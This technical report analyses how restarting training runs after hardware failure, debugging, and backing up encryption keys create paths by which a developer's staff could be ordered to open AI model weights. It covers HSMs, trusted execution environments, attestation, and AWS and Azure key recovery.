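# Disaster recovery, debugging and hardware migration as access paths to AI model weights

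## What a developer stores, what it runs, and which keys open it

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion of them. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture, a much shorter description of how to combine the numbers, can run the model on rented hardware without the developer's help. A thief who has only the weights might be able to infer the architecture from them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) singles out the weights for protection because they condense everything that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4.

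Most work on securing weights is about thieves and assumes that the developer's staff are trying to protect the weights. A government order can instead require those staff to hand the weights over. A developer that wants to be unable to comply has to build its systems so that its own staff cannot open the weights, and some routine jobs make this hard. After hardware fails, engineers must restore a saved copy of the training run to resume training. When a run starts to produce bad numbers, someone must debug it, which often means looking at the numbers. The weights must also eventually move to new machines, which do not hold the old machines' keys.

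### Weights and checkpoints

A model with 2 trillion parameters (here, the same as weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single consumer solid-state drive. That size is realistic. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault at Meta traced to 32 corrupted parameters out of 2 trillion.

A training run takes up far more. At intervals the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the whole run from which training can continue: the weights, the state of the optimizer and the position in the training data. The optimizer is the procedure that decides how far to move each weight at every step. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients (a gradient measures how the model's error responds to a change in that weight) and one of their squares. During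 training the weight itself takes four bytes, because a coarser number would round small updates away, and each of the two averages takes four more:

2 trillion weights × (4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 24 terabytes

*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 bytes per weight, which would make 28 terabytes, because it includes the two-byte working copy that the chips compute with. *LLMTailor* (2026) similarly reports that a checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the two-byte model. Developers can't safely save space by leaving the averages out, because training that resumes without them can become unstable or noisy.

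The optimizer's 16 terabytes hardly matter for secrecy, though, because a person who can read a checkpoint can discard them, round the remaining 8 terabytes down to one byte per weight, and take the 2-terabyte model. So a checkpoint needs the same protection as the finished model, and a long run leaves many checkpoints in several places. The system that Han and colleagues built keeps recent changes in the memory of the machine that made them and of a neighbouring machine. It also sends full copies to remote storage, because a power failure across a rack would wipe out both of the nearer copies. The remote copy has to outlast the machines that wrote it. The key that opens it does too, and that requirement causes much of the difficulty with restoring.

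### The chain of keys

Developers can encrypt files of this size by a standard method, envelope encryption, which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sets out in the documentation of its key management service. A data key encrypts the file, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. Saving a checkpoint goes like this:

1. The training machine obtains a fresh data key, a random number of 256 bits, and encrypts the checkpoint with it. The cipher also computes a tag over the result, so that any later change to the file shows up.
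2. The key service encrypts the data key under the wrapping key. The output is a wrapped data key, which is useless by itself.
3. The machine erases the readable data key and stores the wrapped one next to the encrypted checkpoint.

To open the checkpoint, a machine sends the wrapped data key to the key service, gets the readable data key back and decrypts the file itself. The key service receives only 32 bytes, not the 24-terabyte checkpoint. Replacing the wrapping key also takes little computation, because the developer re-encrypts only the small data keys, not the large files.

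The wrapping key also needs protection, so another key can encrypt it, and a third can encrypt that one. The key at the top of this chain, the root key, must remain unencrypted, or nobody could open the others. It normally sits in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and uses them without releasing them. In large training runs, each GPU saves its own slice of the checkpoint, so a single save can produce thousands of files with thousands of data keys, all of which can depend on one root key.

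The companies that run HSMs say the devices protect that key well. AWS states that its HSMs decrypt a key only in volatile memory and only for the few milliseconds an operation takes, and that nobody, including its own operators, has any way to view or export a readable key, even during disaster recovery. Administrative actions on the devices require a quorum of several employees.

None of this stops a person with permission from reading the weights. The HSM keeps the root key inside, but it gives data keys to any caller its access policy allows, and a data key is all anyone needs to open a file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI developer, points out that decrypting a model then depends on being authorised in the policy rather than knowing the key. It gives the example of an attacker who takes over the administrator's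 account at the cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that protects them, and makes one edit to the policy to give himself permission to decrypt. An employee carrying out an order can do the same from his own account.

### Why encryption alone cannot close the weights

An encrypted messaging service can deliver messages without reading them because the users' phones hold the keys, so an order served on the company for a message produces ciphertext. A developer that runs its own model, by contrast, needs the weights in readable form, because its accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) multiply them with the input whenever the model runs. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, would in principle remove this need, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. A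 readable copy of the weights therefore exists all day on machines that the developer owns or rents.

On an ordinary server, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), that copy is readable by the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones), and anyone with physical access and enough skill. The usual remedy is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a TEE has two main properties, isolation and remote attestation.

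Isolation is the simpler of the two. On the machine that Asad and Grunseid tested, an Intel server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, the processor encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine with keys that the host never possesses. The links between the processor and the GPUs, and among the GPUs, are also encrypted. To prevent leaks, this mode stops NVIDIA's profiling tool from tracing what runs on the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the same rule for TEEs in general, with breakpoints, traces and counters disabled. These restrictions make it harder to find out why a training run went wrong.

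Isolation would do little to protect the weights if the operator could load a program that writes them to disk. Attestation addresses this by letting an outsider check what software the TEE has loaded. When the TEE starts, the hardware computes a measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of that software, and signs a statement containing it. The manufacturer's certificates let the outsider check the signature. A key service can then use the result to decide whether to release the data key, in a sequence that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. The TEE opens a secure channel to the key service and sends its signed statement, a newly generated public key and the wrapped data key. The service checks the signature and compares the measurement with those on its list. If it finds a match, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it under the TEE's new public key and sends it back. The host relays this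 traffic but cannot read it, because only the TEE holds the matching private key.

The measurement identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is harmless, so the protection depends on which measurements are on the approved list. In IETF's *RFC 9334*, the internet standards body's architecture for attestation, the machine supplies evidence and a verifier appraises it under a policy that somebody has to write. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for its confidential virtual machines, the model's owner defines the approved measurements and a key-release authority applies them. NVIDIA says the protection does not cover a malicious software image from the model's provider, a compromised administrator of the key release, side channels (leaks through timing or power use, for example) or physical attack. An administrator who obeys a government order can give the same access as a compromised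 one.

How well the hardware boundary holds is unsettled. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the hardware was secure. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) examined NVIDIA's design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, but had to reconstruct it from the outside because the system is proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that TEEs were never built to withstand sustained attack by the most capable adversaries. A state that can order a developer's staff to open the weights may also employ people who could attack the chip.

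### Sealing

A TEE loses the contents of its memory when it loses power, so programs inside it use sealing to store secrets outside. The program encrypts the data with a key derived from the processor. According to Intel's *Video Series* on SGX, only the system that sealed the data can unseal it. Sealing involves no key shares to collect from employees and no policy to edit.

The programmer must choose what else the key depends on, and Intel offers two options. The first ties the key to the exact measurement of the program, so only an identical copy can open the data, and a version with even one line corrected cannot. The second ties the key to whoever signed the program. Later versions from the same signer can then read what earlier versions sealed, which makes software updates easy, but the holder of the signing key can also write a new program that unseals the data and prints it.

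Neither option yields a backup. When the processor fails, everything sealed to it becomes permanently unreadable. A developer that had sealed the only key to a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars would lose the run if that one chip failed. Practical systems therefore keep a copy of the key where people can retrieve it, and those people can be ordered to do so.

### Access paths

An access path is any procedure that lets a person obtain readable weights or run code of their choice on them. The definition includes running code because a program that can read the weights can also copy them. Most access paths exist for good operational reasons and tend to take one of the following forms.

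A recoverable key, unlike a sealed key, is one that people can restore after the hardware holding it is lost. The people who can restore it to a replacement device after a fire can also restore it to a device in an official's office, unless the design includes a check on where the key is going.

Break-glass access is an emergency procedure that suspends the normal access rules for a limited time and records what engineers do. The record discourages engineers from abusing the procedure, since somebody will read it afterwards. It does not protect against engineers who are following an order, because they would act openly.

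Code approval is the power to decide which software may run on the weights, and developers usually exercise it by signing the software. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, would allow only signed code on the machines that hold the weights. This rule is strong against intruders, but if a developer is ordered to hand over the weights, the outcome depends on whoever holds the signing key. The program that loads a model into a TEE already has to decrypt the weights, so a small change and a signature would turn it into a program that exports them.

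### Four degrees of access

Developers describe their protections as lists of mechanisms, and a long list can hide the fact that the staff, acting together, could still open everything. A blunter test is to ask what the staff could produce if an order arrived and every employee, including the chief executive, obeyed it. Whether the order is lawful and whom it binds vary by country, but the test concerns only what the staff are able to do. It sorts systems into four degrees.

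| Degree | Who can open the weights | What the staff could produce if all obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individual engineers can read them | The weights, at once, from one person |
| 2 | A quorum can read them | The weights, once enough people have assembled |
| 3 | Nobody reads them, but a quorum approves new code | The weights, once the quorum has approved a program that exports them |
| 4 | Nobody can read them or run new code on them | Encrypted files, and whatever the running model outputs |

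Security teams care most about the step from the first degree to the second because, if five people must act together, a thief has to corrupt or deceive all five. Under the obedience test, this step gains almost nothing, because an order addressed to the company reaches all five at once. A quorum helps against such an order only if some of its members refuse or the order cannot bind them.

The third degree is much weaker than it looks. A developer at this degree can truthfully tell a court that none of its employees can read the weights, but the court would naturally respond by ordering them to approve a program that can. Writing and testing the program would take them a few days, perhaps less, and the developer would then be in the same position as one at the second degree.

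Only the fourth degree passes. It corresponds to the no-access design discussed in the following sections, a system in which the developer's entire staff, acting together, could neither read the weights nor run new code on them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may wish to keep the weights confidential from the start of training, so that even the owner has no direct access. They name training inside a TEE as one way to do this but do not pursue the design. The closest hardware proposal is the "secure weight module" in *AI Security Priorities*, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the computation internally and expose only a minimal interface for inference and perhaps a few other functions. It would have no general-purpose software layer and so, in its strictest form, nothing for a signing key to approve. No such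 device is on the market.

Even at the fourth degree, the staff can switch the model off, delete it, or give an official an account with unlimited use. A large enough collection of a model's outputs also helps in training an imitation. The design protects the weights, but a government that only wants to use the model doesn't need them. The test also leaves out people outside the company. The kind of accelerators the SL5 draft calls for accept firmware, the low-level software that enforces isolation and attestation, only if the chip's manufacturer has signed it, so the manufacturer's employees would need an obedience test too.

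A developer can easily hold its weights at several degrees at once. Its public service may run in TEEs under a strict approval process, which is the third degree, while its training cluster writes checkpoints to storage that a dozen engineers can read, which is the first. In that case, the order will be for the checkpoint. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make a similar point about theft. They warn that insecure backups can defeat the confidentiality of a model even when its inference is well protected, and that a model trained outside a TEE has already existed unencrypted before it is secured. The degree that counts is the lowest one at which any copy is held, and during training the most exposed copy is likely to be the checkpoint from which the next restart will load.

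## Restarting a training run after hardware fails

A large run often reloads its latest checkpoint because most developers train synchronously. Every GPU works on the same step and exchanges gradients with the others before moving on, so if one fails, the whole job goes back to the last checkpoint. On a Meta run of about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs per server, that is about nine restarts a day. If each restart required an engineer to open the checkpoint, the developer would have to keep people with access to the weights on call around the clock, and any of them could be given an order.

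### From the failure to the next training step

The system first has to notice the failure and find the machine that caused it. A crash usually leaves an error message. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with such a message, detection takes about a minute and finding the machine takes 2 to 15 minutes. A hang leaves no message, so the job sits idle until the communication library times out. That takes ten minutes by default according to *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and 30 or 60 minutes according to the ByteDance paper. Meta's engineers shortened the wait with a tool that records every 5 to 20 seconds which exchanges each GPU has joined, and works out which GPU the rest are waiting for. When they tested it by injecting about 1,500 faults, it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. The records are typically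 under a megabyte per GPU and describe the communication, not the weights, so this step needs no key and nobody has to look at the model. Inside a TEE, outside tracing is switched off, so the approved software would have to produce the records itself.

The run then needs a replacement machine. When Meta's system returned all the GPUs to the company's private cloud and requested a new set, the wait could reach five minutes, so the engineers now reserve a few standby machines. ByteDance sizes its standby pool from each machine's daily failure rate, keeping enough to cover 99% of the cases in which several machines fail together. A standby checks its own hardware, installs the software and sleeps until the system wakes it. By the time a technician repairs the failed server, its memory will be empty, but its disk may still hold checkpoints, because ByteDance's system also saves them to local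 disks. Encrypting the disk with a key held only in the server's memory would prevent anyone who removes the disk from reading the checkpoints.

The GPUs then rebuild their connections. At Meta this took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. In a cluster built on TEEs, the machines would also agree on encryption keys for these connections. A new machine would have to prove at this point what software it is running, because it would receive the gradients and possibly the weights over the same connections.

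The restarting job first opens stored files at this point, when each GPU fetches its slice of the checkpoint from remote storage. Because every slice can have its own data key, the key service can receive thousands of requests almost at once.

Training then resumes, but the first step can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds because the software has to prepare its data and compile code for the GPUs. The job also has to repeat any work it did after the checkpoint. Meta's restart at 98,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes, not counting this repeated work. That figure is based on very few measurements because tests at that size are so expensive.

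### How often people step in

Despite the restarts, Meta's 32,000-GPU run spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training, a share engineers call effective training time. Salpekar and colleagues sort its 678 unexpected interruptions by cause and comment on how some were resolved.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share | Reported handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory (HBM) | 155 | 22.9% | |
| PCIe devices (SSDs and GPUs) | 122 | 18.0% | Automation removed the faulty servers |
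| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% | |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% | |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% | |
| Host maintenance | 42 | 6.2% | |
| Operating system kernel faults | 39 | 5.8% | Automation handled them, usually by rebooting |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% | |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% | Often needed manual investigation |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% | |
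| SSDs | 30 | 4.4% | |
| Five smaller causes, including unknown | 20 | 2.9% | |

The paper specifically reports that automation handled 161 interruptions, just under a quarter of the total. For most of the others, it says only that automation often handled reliability problems well. The clearest exceptions are the 37 numerical errors, which engineers often had to trace by hand. The 48 software bugs probably needed people too, since a restart may get the job going again but somebody still has to write the fix. If so, about one interruption in eight needed a person's judgement about a faulty server or a piece of code, but none of that work required restoring the checkpoint by hand.

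Automation was already doing most of this work two years earlier. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on an earlier family of models, a run on 16,000 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days. Planned maintenance and operators' changes caused 47 of the stops, and unexpected faults caused the other 419. Significant manual intervention was needed only three times. The report does not define "significant", so engineers may have intervened in smaller ways more often.

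ByteDance reports that across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, its automated system resolved 32.5% of failures by removing a machine, 22.7% by retrying and 9.2% by reverting to an earlier version of the code. For another 1.2%, it had to replay part of the job on groups of machines until it found the faulty one. One three-month job on 9,600 GPUs reached 97% effective training time.

Smaller teams may still restart runs by hand. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training models of 2 and 7 billion parameters and starting one of 40 billion. Its engineers had to submit a new job manually after every interruption, although the scheduler could have done this automatically. Submitting a job doesn't involve reading the weights, but on an ordinary cluster the job runs under the engineer's account, and an account that can load the checkpoint can also copy it. Automating the submission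 wouldn't remove this access unless the engineer's account also lost permission to read the files.

### How often to save

The time between checkpoints determines how much work a failure destroys. *CHECKMATE* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the loss for Llama 3, whose engineers saved a checkpoint every 30 minutes. Each failure lost 15 minutes of work on average, or 4,096 GPU-hours across 16,384 GPUs. Over 419 failures, this came to 1.7 million GPU-hours, or about $15 million at cloud prices.

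Saving more often loses less work but slows the training. Engineers have balanced the two since the 1970s with a formula associated with Young and Daly. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, use a newer version that also counts the time a restart takes:

T_c = T_s + √(T_s² + 2 × T_s × (T_f + T_r))

Here T_c is the best interval between checkpoints, T_s the training time lost to each save, T_f the time between failures and T_r the time to restart. The share of time spent on useful training is then:

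A = T_f × (1 − T_s / T_c) / (T_f + T_c / 2 + T_r)

The numerator is the time between failures minus the time spent saving checkpoints. The denominator adds the restart time and half a checkpoint interval of repeated work.

Take the Llama 3 run as an example. Its 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days give T_f = 186 minutes. Wan and colleagues say that recovery at around 10,000 GPUs often takes more than ten minutes, so let T_r = 10. Suppose each save costs 10 seconds of training, or 0.167 minutes. Then:

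T_c = 0.167 + √(0.028 + 0.333 × 196) = 8.3 minutes

A = 186 × (1 − 0.020) / (186 + 4.1 + 10) = 91%

With the 30-minute interval the same formula gives 88%.

If a quorum had to meet to release the key before each restart, and this took 30 minutes, T_r would rise to 40 minutes. By the same formula, the best achievable share would then fall from 91% to 79%. Each failure would leave 16,384 GPUs idle for an extra half hour, or 8,192 GPU-hours. A developer therefore has a strong commercial reason to restart without human approval, whatever it thinks about government orders.

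### Recovery from the memory of other GPUs

At 100,000 GPUs, choosing a better checkpoint interval no longer helps much. Meta's team puts the time between failures at 18 minutes and the restart at 10, which leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. In response, the team built a system that usually restores the weights without reading a stored checkpoint.

They divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs. Each replica holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on its own data, and the replicas exchange gradients at the end of each step. When a GPU fails, the other 11 replicas drop its replica from the exchange and keep training. After the failed replica gets a new machine and restarts, its GPUs copy the weights and the optimizer's state from their counterparts in a healthy replica. Each healthy GPU writes its state to its machine's ordinary memory, and the recovering GPU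 copies it from there.

By the time the copy arrives, the other replicas are already working on the next step, so the joining replica would normally stay one step behind. To avoid this, Meta's system has the joining replica load the state from the end of step 99 while the healthy replicas train step 100. When the replicas add up their gradients, the joining replica contributes zeros but receives the same total as the others. It then applies the same update and starts step 101 in the same state as the others.

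This recovery uses only one stored file, which holds the position in the training data. The system still writes a full checkpoint to remote storage every 100 steps in case everything has to reboot. At 20 seconds a step, that is one checkpoint every 33 minutes. An ordinary synchronous run that failed every 18 minutes on average would reach its next checkpoint only about one time in six.

The gain that Salpekar and colleagues report is from 44% to 80% effective training time. They assume that a failure stalls all the replicas for 3 minutes, after which 11 of the 12 train for 7 minutes while the last one recovers. All 12 then train for the remaining 8 minutes:

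(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The paper prints the factor as 11/18, which would give 68%. With 12 replicas the factor should be 11/12, which gives the paper's 80% under its assumptions.

Those assumptions are partly extrapolation. The team ran one full-size test, shutting down a single replica. Training stalled for about three minutes when the replica failed and for about another 100 seconds when it rejoined. They traced 90 seconds of the first stall to a bug and a mechanism that smooths power use. They worked out a remedy for each but had not yet repeated the test. With the measured stall times, the formula gives 72%.

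The 18 minutes between failures matter even more. Scaling up Meta's failure rate at 32,000 GPUs in proportion gives one failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, and at that rate an ordinary synchronous run would reach 80% without any new system. Lee and colleagues start from the higher failure rate of the Llama 3 run and estimate one failure every 30 minutes at 96,000 GPUs. The paper doesn't reconcile its two rates.

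Smaller experiments support the general idea. Zhao and colleagues keep a copy of each machine's state in a neighbour's memory and refresh it at every step. On 128 GPUs, this cut recovery from about 1,000 seconds to 29. In *FAILBENCH*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) restored a small model from memory in about 17 milliseconds on a cluster of eight GPUs, though reconnecting the machines took seconds. AWS already sells a service of this kind. In *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports checkpointless training* (2025), AWS claims that its own product achieves more than 95% useful training time on thousands of accelerators. It also advertises recovery "with zero manual intervention".

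Recovery from memory appeals to a developer worried about orders because ordinary failures no longer require anyone or anything to decrypt the stored weights. But it also opens a new access path. Any machine that the job accepts as a replacement receives the weights from its peers, so an engineer who can enrol a machine of his choice gets a copy without using the key service. To close this path, the healthy machines would have to check the replacement's attestation before sending it anything.

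The gradients need protecting too. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a system in which network switches copy the gradients to a separate group of machines, which apply them to an old checkpoint to keep an up-to-date copy of the model. An engineer with one old checkpoint and a tap on an unencrypted network could reconstruct the current model in the same way.

### Releasing a key with nobody present

A hardware failure doesn't change the software. If people approved the software's measurement when the run began, the key service can apply that approval to every later replacement machine without a new approval.

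NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a documentation page for its protected containers, describes open-source software called Trustee that can do this. Trustee checks evidence about both the GPU and the processor, and by default it rejects any machine without valid evidence.

AWS offers something similar in its key service. Since September 2025, it has supported attestation for ordinary virtual machines as well as for its small isolated enclaves. The customer builds a machine image, obtains its measurements and writes them into the key's policy. A replacement machine started from that image can then obtain the data key.

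The same method works for a disk that remains after its machine is gone. *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs*, a talk abstract from the All Systems Go! conference, describes a virtual machine that encrypts its disk with a random key at first boot and leaves the key with a broker. At each later boot, the broker releases the key only after verifying the machine's identity.

Automatic key release doesn't by itself prevent manual decryption. AWS's documentation warns that a key created without a custom policy gives the account that owns it full access, including permission to decrypt. A developer could set up attestation correctly for its machines and still leave an administrator able to decrypt every checkpoint from a laptop. AWS recommends a more restrictive policy, but the protection then depends on who can loosen that policy.

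The developer must also decide which machines qualify. If attestation checks only the software, any genuine machine running the approved image will pass, including one in a government laboratory where specialists are trying to break into the chip. A list of permitted machines would exclude that one, but the list would have to include the standby machines from the start. Once those ran out, somebody would have to add more, and that person would have some control over where the weights can go.

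### When the key service is down

If the key service is down, a training run already in progress can continue because the weights are in the GPUs' memory. But when a machine next fails, its replacement cannot get a key.

In Meta's design, the run would shrink one replica at a time. If failures struck at random every 18 minutes and no replica could return, 9 or 10 of the 12 would still be running after 50 minutes, and about 5 after three hours. Key services have had outages of both lengths. Axinom (2025), which supplies encryption keys for protected video, reported a worldwide failure of its key service lasting about 50 minutes. Customers could not fetch keys for preparing new videos, but the separate service for playing existing ones kept working. IsDown (2026), a site that tracks outages, reproduces a notice from the cloud company OVHcloud about a three-hour failure of its key service in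 one region.

Standby machines can reduce the effect of a key service outage by fetching their keys in advance and holding them in protected memory. Training machines can keep a data key in reserve for the next few checkpoints, and the key service can run at several sites. None of these measures requires anyone to have access to the weights, but holding a key in the memory of many idle machines gives an attacker more places to look for it.

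A site-wide power failure is much worse because it erases every machine's memory at once. The run can then restart only from the stored checkpoint, and only after the key service is working again.

### What still needs a person

Recovering from a hardware failure does not require human access to the weights. Software can detect the fault, swap the machine, reconnect the GPUs and load the state, and the key service can check the replacement machine by attestation. Companies already automate the first four steps at scale. Attestation is available as a product, but published accounts of large training runs don't show whether it can keep up when thousands of machines restart together inside TEEs.

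People get involved again when the software changes. Of about 55,000 incidents that Wan and colleagues recorded at ByteDance over three months, 17.3% were manual restarts to change code or data. Engineers there also save up less urgent changes and apply them at the next hardware failure, or after 24 hours if none occurs. New code needs new approval, so a restart that combines a hardware repair with a code update would be a convenient time to introduce a program that exports the weights. Separating the two would require extra restarts, but hardware repairs could then proceed under the existing approval. ByteDance's system can also return to earlier code automatically, which would require keeping the older version on the approved list, along with any flaws that the newer one fixed.

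In the other case, the key service itself is lost. If its hardware and root key are destroyed, the stored checkpoints are useless unless someone has kept a way to restore that key.

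## Backing up the keys against the loss of a site

A root key is only 32 bytes, so it is easy to copy, but it is hard to decide who or what can open the copy. An HSM keeps its root key inside, so if every online HSM is destroyed, something else must be able to open the backup. If people can open it, using shares of the key or credentials that restore it, a government can order them to do so. If other hardware can open it, the developer has to make sure that one event can't destroy both sets of hardware and that nobody can enrol their own device as a spare.

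### Two recent losses

In September 2025 a fire in Daejeon wrecked a data centre that ran many of the South Korean government's computer systems. Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025) traces it to lithium-ion batteries that contractors were moving away from the servers as a precaution. According to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*, the fire destroyed 96 systems, and operators shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat. Only one of the 96 had no backup, a shared drive holding 858 terabytes of officials' files. That is about as much data as 36 of the 24-terabyte checkpoints calculated earlier.

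The other 95 systems kept their data but still went down. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that none of the 96 had a standby server at another site. Likewise, a copy of the keys in a safe saves the data, but the service keeps running only if there is a live copy at another site.

The second loss came in a war, when Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain on 1 March 2026. AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate data centres with their own power and cooling, so that a region can survive the loss of one. The strikes took two of the three Emirati zones offline at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Bahrain lost one zone in March and another in April, which shut down the whole region. By the end of April AWS expected recovery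 to take several months, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a status notice from MongoDB, a database company with customers there.

Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that on 15 September AWS gave up on recovering data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the Emirati zones. Most customers had already left because AWS began urging them to move after the first damage in March, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel.

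The AWS notices quoted in these reports concern data and resources and don't mention keys, but a key also normally belongs to one region. AWS's *How do I migrate my Security, Identity and Compliance resources* warns that keys in its key management service (KMS) cannot move between regions, so a customer must decrypt the data in the region it is leaving. A developer that had copied its encrypted checkpoints from Bahrain to Europe but left the only wrapping key in Bahrain would have been unable to open the copies, at least until AWS restored the key somewhere else.

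### Offline HSMs at AWS

AWS handles ordinary failures through redundancy. It runs the key service in at least three zones of every region, and any HSM in the region can load a customer's encrypted key and use it. This arrangement needs no human help, but it fails if a region loses all its HSMs or the stored copies of the encrypted keys.

AWS's *Durability protection* describes backup HSMs that are kept switched off. AWS groups its HSMs into domains, and every HSM in a domain can open the same customers' keys. The offline HSMs are full members of these domains. AWS keeps them, with the credentials to use them, in safes inside monitored rooms at several independent locations. Opening a safe takes at least one security officer and one operator of the key service, from separate teams. Internal policy also requires a quorum of operators to be present when anyone uses the contents.

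AWS also stores encrypted tokens recording the state of each domain, and spare copies of the customers' encrypted keys. Together these parts imply a recovery along the following lines:

1. Staff from the two teams open a safe and take out an HSM and its credentials.
2. A quorum of operators brings the HSM online.
3. The HSM, as a member of the domain, reads the stored token and recovers the keys that the domain shares.
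4. It can then open the customers' encrypted keys from the spare copies, and the service resumes.

The staff don't see the key itself at any step because, according to AWS, KMS cannot export it in readable form. So if the government ordered Amazon's security officers and operators to open the safes, it would get a working key service, subject to the same customer policies as before.

The government could also order Amazon to change the software. AWS (2022) told customers that staff must wipe an HSM in service before updating its software, and that new software needs review by several employees and a quorum of operators. These rules make it hard for one dishonest employee to steal a key. But if the domain's rules let a quorum admit a new HSM, Amazon as a company could still write a version that exports keys, load it onto a blank HSM and admit that HSM to the domain. Amazon's staff would then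 hold its customers' keys at the third degree of the obedience test.

The government would still find it easier to go through the developer's engineers who can edit the key's policy, because the offline HSMs preserve their permission to edit it along with the key.

AWS's durability protections do not cover a key that a developer generates itself and imports into KMS. After a regional failure, AWS may ask the developer to import the key again, and it makes the customer responsible for keeping it. A developer that imports its root key to avoid relying on Amazon's staff therefore has to store another copy and decide again who can open it.

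### The security domain at Azure

Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, leaves last-resort recovery to the customer. Its Managed HSM product gives each customer three HSM partitions on separate racks. According to Microsoft, when one fails, the service starts a replacement on healthy hardware. The replacement opens an attested connection to a surviving partition, the two exchange the secrets, and the replacement seals them to its own processor. No person takes part in this process. This is close to what a no-access design needs, a backup that only other hardware can open.

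All three partitions are normally in one data centre, though, so a single fire could destroy them. A customer can pay for a live copy in a second region. Changes reach it within six minutes, so Microsoft advises waiting that long before using a new key there. This delay hardly matters for checkpoints, since a developer rarely creates new wrapping keys and can wait for each one to reach the copy before using it.

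If no live copy survives, the customer needs the security domain. This is an encrypted file containing the credentials, the data-wrapping key and the initial backup needed to rebuild the HSM from scratch. The customer creates at least three pairs of RSA keys (each pair has a public half that encrypts and a private half that decrypts) and sends Microsoft the public halves, which protect the file. Microsoft recommends making the pairs on a machine with no network connection and keeping the private halves offline, on separate devices in separate places. Recovery works like this:

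1. The customer creates a new HSM in another region and puts it in recovery mode.
2. It downloads from the new HSM a public key made for this transfer, which Microsoft calls the exchange key.
3. A quorum of key holders uses the private halves to open the security domain and upload it to the new HSM.
4. The customer takes a backup of the new HSM, which the procedure requires, and then restores the latest full backup of the old one.

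Microsoft says it cannot recover the security domain, and its *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* warns that customers who lose it could lock themselves out. By contrast, many users of BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, store their recovery keys with the company.

An order to Microsoft to open the security domain would therefore fail. The government would have to go to the customer's key holders, who are usually the developer's own employees. They could comply even if there had been no disaster, because the four steps don't require the old HSM to have failed. A quorum could build a duplicate while the original kept serving the training run. Restoring the backup also restores the old permissions, so anyone who could decrypt before can decrypt on the duplicate.

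Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* says that no Microsoft operator can act alone in this recovery. That is true of the security domain, but Microsoft also updates the service's firmware and software without involving the customer. If the attestation check between partitions accepts any version that Microsoft has signed, Microsoft could write a version that receives the secrets and exports them.

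### Four places for a root key

A developer protecting weights can combine or adapt these arrangements, but it has four basic choices.

| Backup | What a lost site costs | Who can open the key | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held by staff | Hours or days, until a quorum meets | The quorum, at any time | Holders lose their shares, or obey an order |
| Live copies in HSMs at other sites | Minutes of recent changes at most | Whoever can change the policy or enrol an HSM | One fault or mistake reaches every copy |
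| Shares held partly outside the company | Days, perhaps weeks | Staff and outsiders acting together | Outsiders refuse, close down or believe a false disaster |
| No backup | Everything under the key | Nobody | One fire |

Developers who split a key among staff can use secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. For a quorum of three, the developer draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key, and gives each holder one point on it. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore the key. Two points are consistent with every possible key, so two dishonest holders learn nothing about the key.

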